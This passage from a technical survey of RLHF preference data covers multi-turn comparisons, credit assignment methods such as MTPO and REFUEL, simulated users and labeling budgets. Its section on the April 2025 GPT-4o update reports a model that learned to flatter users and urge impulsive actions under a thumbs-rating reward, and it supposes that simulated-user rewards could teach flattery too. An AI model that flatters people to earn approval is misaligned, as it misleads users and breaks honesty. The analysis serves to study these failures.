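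| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Last reply only | 3.5 turns of history on average |
| LMArena, 2025 | about 140,000 | Conversations with two models | 17.8% multi-turn, first votes only |

### Whose replies are in the history

The earlier turns of a conversation depend on which model wrote the replies and what the annotator chose to ask. A reward model therefore learns to score replies to a particular set of histories, which may be very different from the ones the policy later receives.

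In LMArena's later rounds of voting, how often a model wins can depend on which model wrote the earlier replies. When a user continues after voting, both new models receive the winning reply in their history. Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop from the first round to the second was much smaller when another Gemini model had written the winning reply, and it was smaller still for Gemini 2.5 Flash. LMArena suggests that these models do better with histories from their own family.

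Users' tastes could also explain this result. Someone who has just voted for a Gemini model may like Gemini's style and choose it again. OpenAI's models should then show the same pattern, but their results were mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later rounds than in the first. The safest conclusion is that a model's win rate depends on the conversation history, and that developers should collect at least some comparisons in which the policy wrote the earlier turns.

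NVIDIA's method creates a different mismatch. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from other models. A message such as "the second option sounds good" may therefore refer to a list that is no longer in the conversation. Annotators saw only the new replies, so some may have had to judge responses to messages that made no sense in context.

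When annotators choose a reply at every turn, chance also affects the conversation history. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. If that rate applied to each turn independently, an annotator who repeated a four-turn conversation would make the same first three choices only 31% of the time, so the last comparison would usually follow a different history.

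### When the annotator wrote the prompt

A person who writes a prompt often has an opinion about the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may prefer to hear that it is, and someone who asks a leading question may prefer a reply that accepts its premise. If that person also labels the replies, the reward model can learn to reward agreement.

Bai and colleagues told Anthropic's crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement may have come from the crowdworkers judging answers to their own questions, but the researchers may also have had different standards or checked more carefully.

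A direct test would have two people label the same pairs of replies, one who wrote the prompts and one who didn't. If the writer chose the more agreeable reply more often, the difference would measure this bias.

Sparrow's raters and NVIDIA's annotators judged replies to messages they had not written, which removes most of this incentive. But an outsider can only judge whether the letter looks good, whereas the tenant knows whether it fits the facts. A developer could have the person who wrote the message judge whether the reply met their need, and have an outsider check whether it was true.

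### What happens after a bad reply

Choosing at every turn also gives the reward model histories with fewer mistakes than those in ordinary use. Suppose a fifth of a policy's replies contain a serious mistake, and the annotator picks a reply without one whenever either of the two is sound. A mistake then enters the history only when both replies contain one, which happens 4% of the time. After three turns, about 12% of histories contain a mistake, compared with 49% in ordinary use, where the policy gives one reply per turn.

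The reward model is therefore trained on few examples of a model correcting itself, apologizing for an error or defending one, even though these situations are common in use. Offering more replies to choose from makes the shortage worse. With four, only about 0.5% of histories would contain a mistake after three turns.

Anthropic's red-teaming data has the opposite problem, since each conversation continued from the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues chose this method to explore bad behavior thoroughly. They came to believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue from the better reply.

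That advice keeps the dataset from filling with conversations that have gone badly wrong, but developers who follow it at every turn lose the examples of recovery. A compromise would be to continue a fixed share of conversations from a randomly chosen reply, while still recording which reply the annotator preferred. Some existing methods come close to this. After a tie or a vote that both replies were bad, LMArena passes each side's previous reply to the new model on that side, so some conversations continue from bad replies. For some of the conversations in Llama 2's test prompts, Meta had annotators alternate between ChatGPT and Llama 2, which keeps weak replies that choosing the better reply at every turn would remove.

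### User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings avoid some of these problems because the conversation histories come from real use of the deployed model. But the person who rates the reply also wrote the prompt, so user ratings may reward agreement even more than paid comparisons do. OpenAI encountered this problem when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025.

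The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believed that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because they sometimes favor agreeable replies.

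An added signal can reverse a preference. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering reply 1.5 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the candid reply leads by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the policy learns to flatter.

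OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run without the ratings. The case is therefore good evidence that user ratings can favor agreement, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

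The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because the two had so much in common. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a policy that had learned to earn approval by flattery would also tend to do well on it. Anthropic's split-data test had a similar weakness.

The timing of feedback also matters. A user can give a thumbs-up to a response that encourages them to quit their job long before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI acknowledged a related mistake in its first post about the update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

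Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern its pre-release review. It began adding tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early and comment on them. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training methods and system prompts.

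In its longer account, OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and doesn't say it will stop training on it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the 2020 summarization experiments, was more doubtful. In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

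## Rewarding a whole conversation rather than one reply

In most RLHF for chat, the reward model scores one reply at a time, but users care about the outcome of the whole conversation. OpenAI described this weakness when it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### A reply that loses the comparison and wins the conversation

Let s stand for the conversation up to the user's latest message and a for the policy's reply. The user's next message comes from a distribution P(u | s, a), which depends on that reply. When the conversation ends, it earns a reward R. The value of a reply is the average final reward if the policy π gives that reply now and also writes all the later ones:

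Q(s, a) = average of R, given s and a, with π continuing the conversation.

An ordinary reward model trains the policy to choose the reply with the highest immediate score r(s, a), but the best conversation comes from choosing the reply with the highest Q(s, a), the expected total reward from that reply onward.

Suppose that half of the tenants who ask for a letter to their landlord about a deposit live in England and half in Scotland. The policy can write a letter that cites English law, or ask where the tenant lives. If a reward model scores the letter 2.0 and the question 1.0, it predicts that 73% of raters would prefer the letter. Now suppose that a conversation gets a reward of 1.0 for a correct letter, 0.9 if the correct letter takes a second exchange, and 0 for a wrong letter.

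| First reply | What happens next | Share of tenants | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Tenant lives in England and the letter is right | 50% | 1.0 |
| Letter | Tenant lives in Scotland, notices the error and gets a new letter | 25% | 0.9 |
| Letter | Tenant lives in Scotland and sends the wrong letter | 25% | 0 |
| Question | Tenant answers and gets the right letter | 100% | 0.9 |

Over the whole conversation, starting with the letter scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.725 on average, and starting with the question scores 0.9. The question is therefore the better first reply, even though the letter is preferred when only the first replies are compared.

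This result depends on facts that neither reply contains. If more than about 82% of tenants lived in England, the letter would be the better reply. The result also depends on the policy's skill. If the policy wrote the right letter only 70% of the time after getting the answer, the question would be worth 0.63. The value of a reply therefore changes as the policy trains, and old estimates go out of date.

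Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *CollabLLM*. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing library. Llama 3.1 8B wrote one immediately, with extra steps that the user hadn't requested, such as removing common words. A version trained for collaboration first replied with a question about the user's requirements. A language model judging helpfulness rated the immediate answer as more helpful. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because one contained the wrong function and the other contained none. When the team simulated the next two or three turns and scored the result, the question scored much higher.

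### Which turn deserves the credit?

If a ten-turn conversation ends well, the final reward doesn't show which replies helped. This is the credit assignment problem.

Developers can avoid the need for a simulated user by scoring each reply separately, given the conversation history. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generative reward model for spoken dialogue that reads the whole history and compares the policy's reply with a reference reply. Final-turn comparisons are enough to train such a model, but it would favor the question to the tenant only if the raters had correctly guessed what would follow.

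Scoring the finished conversation once captures the outcome but gives every turn the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, an error and the later repair all receive the same advantage. GRPO also provides no learning signal when every conversation in a group earns the same reward. Each turn's signal also includes noise from the other turns. If eight turns contribute equally and independently to the variation in the final reward, seven eighths of the variation in any one turn's signal comes from the others.

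A developer can instead estimate Q for each turn by continuing the conversation from that point with a simulated user and averaging the final rewards. This takes a lot of computation, because completing a ten-turn conversation once from every turn takes 45 further replies. Wu and colleagues cut the continuations off after a fixed number of turns. A limit of two turns reduces the 45 replies to 17 and gave the best balance of quality and computation in their experiments.

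Some tasks provide a reward at every turn. For these, *UserRL* (2025) describes a scheme called reward-to-go, in which each turn receives its own reward plus a discounted sum of the later ones. A question asked early in the conversation therefore gets some credit for the later success it led to.

### Preferences between finished conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user answers and what the policy does next. Their method learns only from comparisons of finished conversations that started from the same prompt.

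They also drop the assumption that each conversation has a single score. Preferences can be circular. A rater might prefer a patient lesson to a quick one, a quick one to a thorough one, and a thorough one to a patient one, and no set of scores can reproduce that. The team's objective is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

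Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. To approach it, the policy plays against itself. It produces two conversations from the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that each is the better one. A critic predicts one value for each turn, where PPO's usual critic predicts one for each token. The idealized update, called multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(αη) · π(a|s)^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q(s, a)).

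The first two factors keep the new policy close to its starting point and to its current state. The last factor raises the probability of replies that lead to winning conversations. Q is the probability of beating a conversation that the current policy generates from the beginning, minus a penalty for divergence. A reply at turn five therefore counts as good only if the conversation it leads to also beats conversations that went differently from turn one.

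The team proved that this procedure converges to the equilibrium when the policy stores a separate set of probabilities for every possible state of the conversation. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they tested the procedure on a new task called Education Dialogue. The policy plays a teacher who explains a topic to a simulated student. The student prefers a particular style of learning, such as discussion, which the teacher doesn't know in advance. The preferences in this task came from Google's Gemini Ultra rather than from people.

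The comparison included two single-turn baselines. For "single-turn-reward", the judge chose between two replies, with instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation. For "single-turn-value", the team continued the conversation from each reply to the end and had the judge compare the results. They also trained a multi-turn version of ordinary RLHF, with a Bradley-Terry reward model that scored finished conversations. The table shows how often each multi-turn method won, according to a 3B judge (Flan-T5 XL). MTPO-τ is a variant that plays against a mixture of the current policy and the starting one.

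| Method | Against supervised fine-tuning | Against single-turn-reward RLHF | Against single-turn-value RLHF | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8% | 60.1% | 59.2% | – |
| MTPO | 90.9% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7% | 64.6% | 63.4% | 58.8% |

The single-turn-value baseline lost by almost as much as the single-turn-reward baseline, although its labels took the conversation's outcome into account. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels become biased once the policy changes and compare only conversations with the same history up to the labeled turn.

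These win rates don't fit a single scale of quality very well. Single-turn-reward RLHF beat the supervised policy 83.6% of the time, and multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn-reward RLHF 60.1% of the time. If each policy had one Bradley-Terry strength, multi-turn RLHF should have beaten the supervised policy about 88% of the time, but it won only 78.8%.

With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the benefit of whole-conversation labels depended on the size of the policy. At 770M parameters, multi-turn RLHF beat the single-turn-reward RLHF baseline only 54.8% of the time, while MTPO-τ beat the same baseline 72.3% of the time, so most of the gain came from self-play. At 3B, multi-turn RLHF beat the baseline 82% of the time and MTPO-τ more than 93%. Gemini Ultra also generated the training preferences, so these figures measure how well each method learned that model's preferences.

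In a second task, a simulated dealer sold a car, and the sale price was an objective measure of success. MTPO with a learned preference model scored 58.6, about the same as training directly on the price (58.4). Multi-turn RLHF, which used a reward model learned from preferences, scored 53.2.

### REFUEL: two futures from the same point

Instead of conversations that differ from the first turn, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, compare ones that share a history and then split. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

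1. The current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The policy writes two different replies at that turn, a and a′.
3. It continues the conversation from each reply to the end.
4. A reward model scores both finished conversations, giving R and R′.

The difference R − R′ is noisy, but on average it equals the difference in value between the two replies. Training then adjusts the policy to minimize

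[ (1/η) · (log π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) − log π(a′|s)/π_old(a′|s)) − (R − R′) ]².

So the policy should favor the better reply in proportion to how much better its conversation turned out. In the earlier tenant example, suppose η = 1 and the policy asks its question 20% of the time and writes the letter 80% of the time. The average difference in reward is 0.9 − 0.725 = 0.175, so one round of training multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.175, or about 1.19. The policy then asks about 23% of the time. REFUEL needs no critic, because any quantity that depends only on the shared history cancels out of the difference.

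REFUEL also avoids training on another model's histories, because the policy writes the earlier turns itself. Gao, Zhan and colleagues tested this separately from the effect of looking ahead. They trained Llama 3 8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B as the simulated user, and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' replies with the starting model's. The baselines in the table used REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends. Each figure is a win rate averaged over the five turns.

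| What the policy trained on | Earlier turns from the dataset | Earlier turns from the policy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| A random turn, scored at the end of the conversation | 54.2% | 56.3% (REFUEL) |

Having the policy write its own histories added about 2.7 points, looking ahead added about the same, and doing both added 4.8. A second round of REFUEL brought the average to 56.6%. Policy-written histories are the easier change to make in an existing single-turn system, though they still require a simulated user.

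The paper also claims that the 8B policy outperformed Llama 3.1 70B in long conversations. At the fifth turn, the 8B policy's win rate against the starting model was 59.4%, compared with 55.4% for the 70B model. With 500 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this gap could be due to chance. At the first turn, the 70B model was far ahead, at 70.4% to 54.6%.

Another test replaced the simulated user with real users' questions from existing datasets, and these questions stayed the same whatever the policy replied. REFUEL again had the highest win rates, 82.8% on Anthropic's data and 79.6% on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning conversations. But looking ahead from the dataset's histories won only 34.4% of the time on UltraInteract, compared with 70.4% for training on the last reply. Looking ahead therefore seems safe only when the policy also writes the history.

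### Turn values learned from logs and outcomes

REFUEL has to simulate the rest of each conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a reward model to predict how a conversation will end. A developer deploys the policy, records complete conversations and their outcomes, and labels every reply with the discounted final reward. If a four-turn negotiation ends in a deal worth 0.8 and the discount is 0.9 per turn, the replies get labels of 0.58, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80. The reward model trained on these labels estimates Q, and ordinary single-turn GRPO can use it. The developer then deploys the new policy and repeats the cycle.

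This works because of a standard result in reinforcement learning. If a new policy's replies score at least as high as the old policy's replies under the old policy's Q in every situation, the new policy does at least as well over the whole conversation. With a learned Q, the guarantee is only approximate.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiation tasks, with Qwen2.5 7B on both sides and four rounds of 400 conversations. The table gives the average discounted reward on new scenarios.

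| Task | Starting policy | GRPO on each turn separately | GRPO with learned turn values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item (one price) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items (Deal or No Deal) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer, five issues | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance, five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

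Turn values helped most in three of the four tasks with several issues, where a negotiator can give way on one to gain on another. They made almost no difference when price was the only issue. On camping supplies, a simpler method that labeled each conversation as a success or failure did best, with 0.54. The policies learned to reach agreement in fewer turns, which the discount rewards directly, but the deals themselves also improved in all six tasks.

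Another approach is to learn how to divide a conversation's reward among its turns. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a language model so that its log-probabilities for the replies, relative to those of a frozen model, add up to a prediction of the outcome. The sum within one turn is that turn's score. In the normalized version, each turn's share of the reward is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all turns. If three turns score 2, 1 and 0 and the final reward is 0.8, they receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07.

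The team compared this with other ways of assigning credit to a 3B policy. They used RLOO, which, like GRPO, measures each conversation against others from the same prompt. The scores below combine task success with a small penalty for length.

| Credit for each turn | Mathematics tutoring | Document writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full reward for every turn | 21.8 | 35.3 | 61.2 |
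| Random shares | 24.0 | 33.5 | 60.8 |
| Shares chosen by a 14B judge | 22.6 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
| Separate rewards for every token | 21.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Learned shares | 29.3 | 39.6 | 66.1 |

Random shares did about as well as giving every turn the full reward, so splitting the reward helps only if the shares are informative. Three human experts then picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The learned shares matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 58 for Gemini 3 Pro. A stronger judge than the 14B model might have assigned credit better than the learned shares did, but it would cost much more to run during training.

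### MUSIC: pairs that differ at every turn

All of these methods need something that can judge a whole conversation, and most open preference data compares only final replies. MUSIC, the method Li and colleagues developed at Princeton and Google DeepMind, creates the missing pairs without human labels:

1. Take a conversation from an existing preference dataset and keep its opening, up to a randomly chosen turn.
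2. Make two copies of this opening, and have a language model write the user's next message in each.
3. In the copy that will be preferred, have an assistant model answer the message directly.
4. In the other copy, have the assistant first rewrite the request as a closely related but different one, then answer the rewritten request well. Keep the answer and discard the rewritten request.
5. Repeat for up to five turns.

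The rejected conversation reads fluently, but each new reply misses the point a little. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both sides. The team added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset and trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They trained a baseline model on the Skywork pairs alone.

They compared the two reward models using best-of-n sampling at each turn of a conversation. A 9B assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, the reward model picked one, and the conversation continued from there for three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations selected by the MUSIC-trained model, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates. On RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 78.6%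 to 82.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the synthetic pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the outcome, so the reward model may have learned preferences specific to Gemini. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that the test conversations were short.

The experiment also lacks a control for the amount of data. Training a third model on 31,000 extra single-turn pairs, made by the same rewriting method, would have shown whether the additional turns mattered. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 examples. If each example was a pair, the baseline trained on each pair about 2.2 times and the MUSIC model about 1.5 times, so some of the gain may come from less repetition.

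The pairs also don't teach a reward model to predict how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation. Each rejected reply is already worse when it appears, so a model could learn to recognize it without predicting what follows. The pairs include nothing like the tenant's question, which looks worse at first but turns out better.

### Is single-turn data enough?

A policy that does badly late in a conversation may be handling the earlier turns poorly, or it may be bad at the task itself. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by testing the same request with and without earlier turns. It places up to seven related exchanges before each prompt from AlpacaEval, a single-turn benchmark, so the final request still makes sense alone. In the "Self" comparison, a judge chooses between a model's answer at the end of the conversation and the same model's answer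 to the bare prompt. A win rate below 50% means that the conversation made the model's answers worse. In the "Absolute" comparison, the judge always compares the model's answer with GPT-4's answer to the bare prompt.

Most models did worse in conversation. The Self score was 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model. Qwen3 8B was an exception at 53.2%.

The team then added 10,000 synthetic conversations to the preference data for Olmo 3 7B and trained the model with DPO, so the policy served as its own reward model. A stronger model wrote the preferred replies and a weaker one wrote the rejected replies. The team also repeated the experiment with the added conversations cut to a single user turn.

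| Preference data | Absolute | Self | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multi-turn data | 37.4 | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| 10,000 more, cut to one turn | 38.6 | 38.9 | 50.1 |
| 10,000 more, cut to at most two turns | 38.1 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| 10,000 more, up to eight turns | 38.7 | 40.9 | 44.9 |
| 20,000 more, up to eight turns | 43.4 | 44.2 | 44.7 |

Graf and colleagues conclude that multi-turn data is vital, but the single-turn version produced about two thirds of the gain in the Self score from 10,000 conversations, and nearly all of the small gain in the Absolute score. It also raised the AlpacaEval score most, which made the Self comparison harder because the model had better single-turn answers to beat. The last row is the best evidence for multi-turn data, but the team didn't test a single-turn version of that larger set, and each result comes from one run. Two-turn conversations worked about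 as well as eight-turn ones, so a developer may not need long conversations.

Single-turn data may thus be nearly enough for a policy that answers self-contained requests after a long history. It is a poor substitute for multi-turn data when an early reply determines what information the policy will have later. TurnWise can't measure this effect because its earlier turns are fixed before the model sees them. The negotiation tasks can measure it, and the single-turn method kept up when price was the only issue but fell behind in most tasks with several issues.

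### What simulated users leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from language models playing the user. They answer questions, stay on topic and rarely act impatient. A simulated user that never leaves trains the policy to ask too many questions. In the tenant example, every tenant answered the question. If more than about 19% had closed the chat instead, and their conversations had earned no reward, asking would have been worth less than writing the letter straight away.

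CollabLLM shows signs of this. On a test of questions about short passages, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the model it started from. It also asked in 28% of the clear cases, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues did test their model on people, paying 201 participants to write a document with one of three assistants. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the starting model and finished 10.4% faster, although some complained that it asked for information they had already given. This is good evidence that the gains from simulated training can carry over to people. But every participant had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show how many would have given up. It also didn't include a policy trained on single-reply rewards, so it couldn't show how much of the improvement came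 from looking ahead.

Some newer methods rely on the simulator even more. *EIBench* (2026) trains a policy to help users with difficult emotions, and rewards each turn according to how the simulated user's emotional state changes. If the simulated user cheers up too easily when praised, the policy will learn to flatter, much as GPT-4o did with real thumbs-up ratings. Logged conversations with real users would avoid this error. Jiang and colleagues designed their method for such logs, but their experiments also used a language model in place of real users.

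## How much preference data, and how to avoid overfitting

After choosing a format for the comparisons, a developer has to decide how many to collect and how much care to take with each. More data usually makes a reward model more accurate, but the gains shrink quickly, and training repeatedly on the same labels can undo some of those gains.

### What a comparison costs

Developers seldom publish what they pay for a comparison, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose a prompt and two replies total 600 words, and a person whose time costs $20 an hour reads 240 words a minute and takes another half minute to decide. Each comparison then takes three minutes and costs $1. At that rate, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would have taken about 71,000 hours. Checking claims with a search engine could easily triple the time, and long conversations take longer to read.

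A language model can label the same pair far more cheaply. A 70B judge needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to read 1,000 tokens. On hardware that delivers 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that takes 0.7 seconds and costs about 0.04 cents. Even if written reasoning made each verdict ten times as expensive and the developer combined ten of them, the label would cost about four cents.

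Human labels are also unreliable. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues chose them partly because their rankings matched the researchers' own. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made the first group more consistent.

We can use these figures to estimate how reliable one label is. Suppose one reply in every pair is really better and each labeler independently picks it with probability q. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². For this to equal 72.6%, q must be about 84%, so roughly one label in six is wrong.

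### One label per pair, or several?

Suppose the developer has $30,000, enough for 30,000 human labels. It could label 30,000 pairs once each, or collect several people's labels for each of a smaller number of pairs and take the majority vote. By a rule of thumb from learning theory, n labels with error rate e are worth about n(1 − 2e)² error-free labels.

| Labels per pair | Pairs | Wrong labels after the vote | Equivalent error-free pairs |
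|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 16% | 13,600 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 7% | 7,300 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 3% | 5,200 |

Collecting one label per pair is the best use of this budget, because labeling a new pair improves the reward model more than labeling an old one again. Three labels per pair become the better choice once preparing a pair costs more than about 2.2 times as much as labeling it, which could happen if someone has to hold a conversation first.

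The calculation treats every disagreement as an error, but some disagreements are differences in taste. If 60% of people prefer the more formal of two letters, collecting one label for each of many such pairs teaches the reward model that the preference is weak. Majority votes would exaggerate the preference, because the formal letter would win about 65% of three-person votes and 68% of five-person votes. Developers who collect several judgments per pair can avoid this by training on the share of votes for each letter instead of just the winner.

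### What more data buys

Gao and colleagues varied both the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gave poor gold rewards. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although the team noted that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

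If human labels are worth about 45% as much as the gold model's error-free ones, as in the budget example, the same threshold would be around 4,400 comparisons.

The smallest datasets also allowed the fewest training steps, which could have explained the threshold. To check this, the team trained a reward model for four passes over the same data, and the gold reward didn't change. One pass over four times as much data, which takes the same number of steps, gave a substantially higher gold reward, so the improvement came from the new comparisons rather than the extra training.

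Gao and colleagues also suspected that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would resist overoptimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Their results weakly supported this. If it is true, a developer deciding between a larger model and more labels could choose whichever lowers that loss at less cost.

### A limit that grows with the logarithm of the data

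The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. It treats the problem as choosing from a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response in the pool is a suitable answer with probability p. When p is higher, comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others.

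With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the policy's divergence, the average gain in gold reward satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term is the limit that applies even with a perfect reward model. The M term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a new prompt. The dataset contains no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. The best a policy can do is pick the highest-scoring suitable response from the dataset, or an unknown one if all the suitable ones are below average.

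Call the gain from that choice Z. For any positive number t, the average of e^(tZ) is at most the sum of the averages for the separate options, which is no more than (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upward, e raised to the average of tZ can't exceed the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A similar argument about divergence gives the same expression with K in place of log(1 + 2pM).

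The paper also constructs a dataset by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. For large datasets and a large enough K, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The upper limit is derived from the number of responses, without regard to label accuracy, so it is the same for noisy labels and doesn't measure the harm from noise.

For example, suppose p is 0.01 and a developer has 100,000 comparisons. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6, and the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations. Doubling the dataset raises the limit by only about 4%. The useful divergence budget is also about 7.6 nats. A policy with a smaller budget can't fully use the data, and a larger budget increases the risk of overoptimization without raising the limit. Once the dataset is large, each tenfold increase in M raises the useful budget by log 10, or 2.3 nats, whatever the value of p.

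The paper's experiments used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. This 500-fold increase raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%, while log M roughly doubles. The limit can rise by more than 40% because it also depends on p, and with p at 0.01 it rises by 84%. Even so, a developer pays 500 times as much for labels and gets less than twice the gain.

On this view, the choice between one label per pair and three matters less than it appears from the budget table, because going from 7,300 to 13,600 error-free pairs raises √(log M) by only about 3%.

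### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, the researchers labeled responses from a 4B policy with a 70B gold model, then trained proxy reward models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They used 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts, using either best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses or a reweighting of those responses that favors high proxy scores. They then fitted a + b√(log M) to these peak rewards. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for.

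| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-n | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | No noise | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | No noise | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | No noise | 0.972 | 0.970 |

In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. Formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M fitted far worse. For the 0.6B model without noise, they reached 0.571 and 0.803 under best-of-n.

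The evidence for the square root is weaker. At 0.6B, a formula with plain log M fitted about as well (0.990 without noise, 0.954 with it). For the two larger models without noise, statistical tests favored the square root. The choice of formula matters mainly for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% as much gain as the whole experiment did under the square-root formula, and 74% as much under plain log M.

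The set-up may also exaggerate how much the first comparisons help. Every training step used 600 comparisons, so training took one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Some of the early improvement may come from extra training steps rather than extra data. Extra passes over the data didn't help in the 2022 experiment, but that experiment used different models and training settings.

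The paper leaves tests with human labels and trained policies to future work. Testing on trained policies is especially important for the divergence budget, because PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The finding that the budget should grow with log M may also apply to PPO, but the specific values in nats probably won't.

### Why one pass is usually enough

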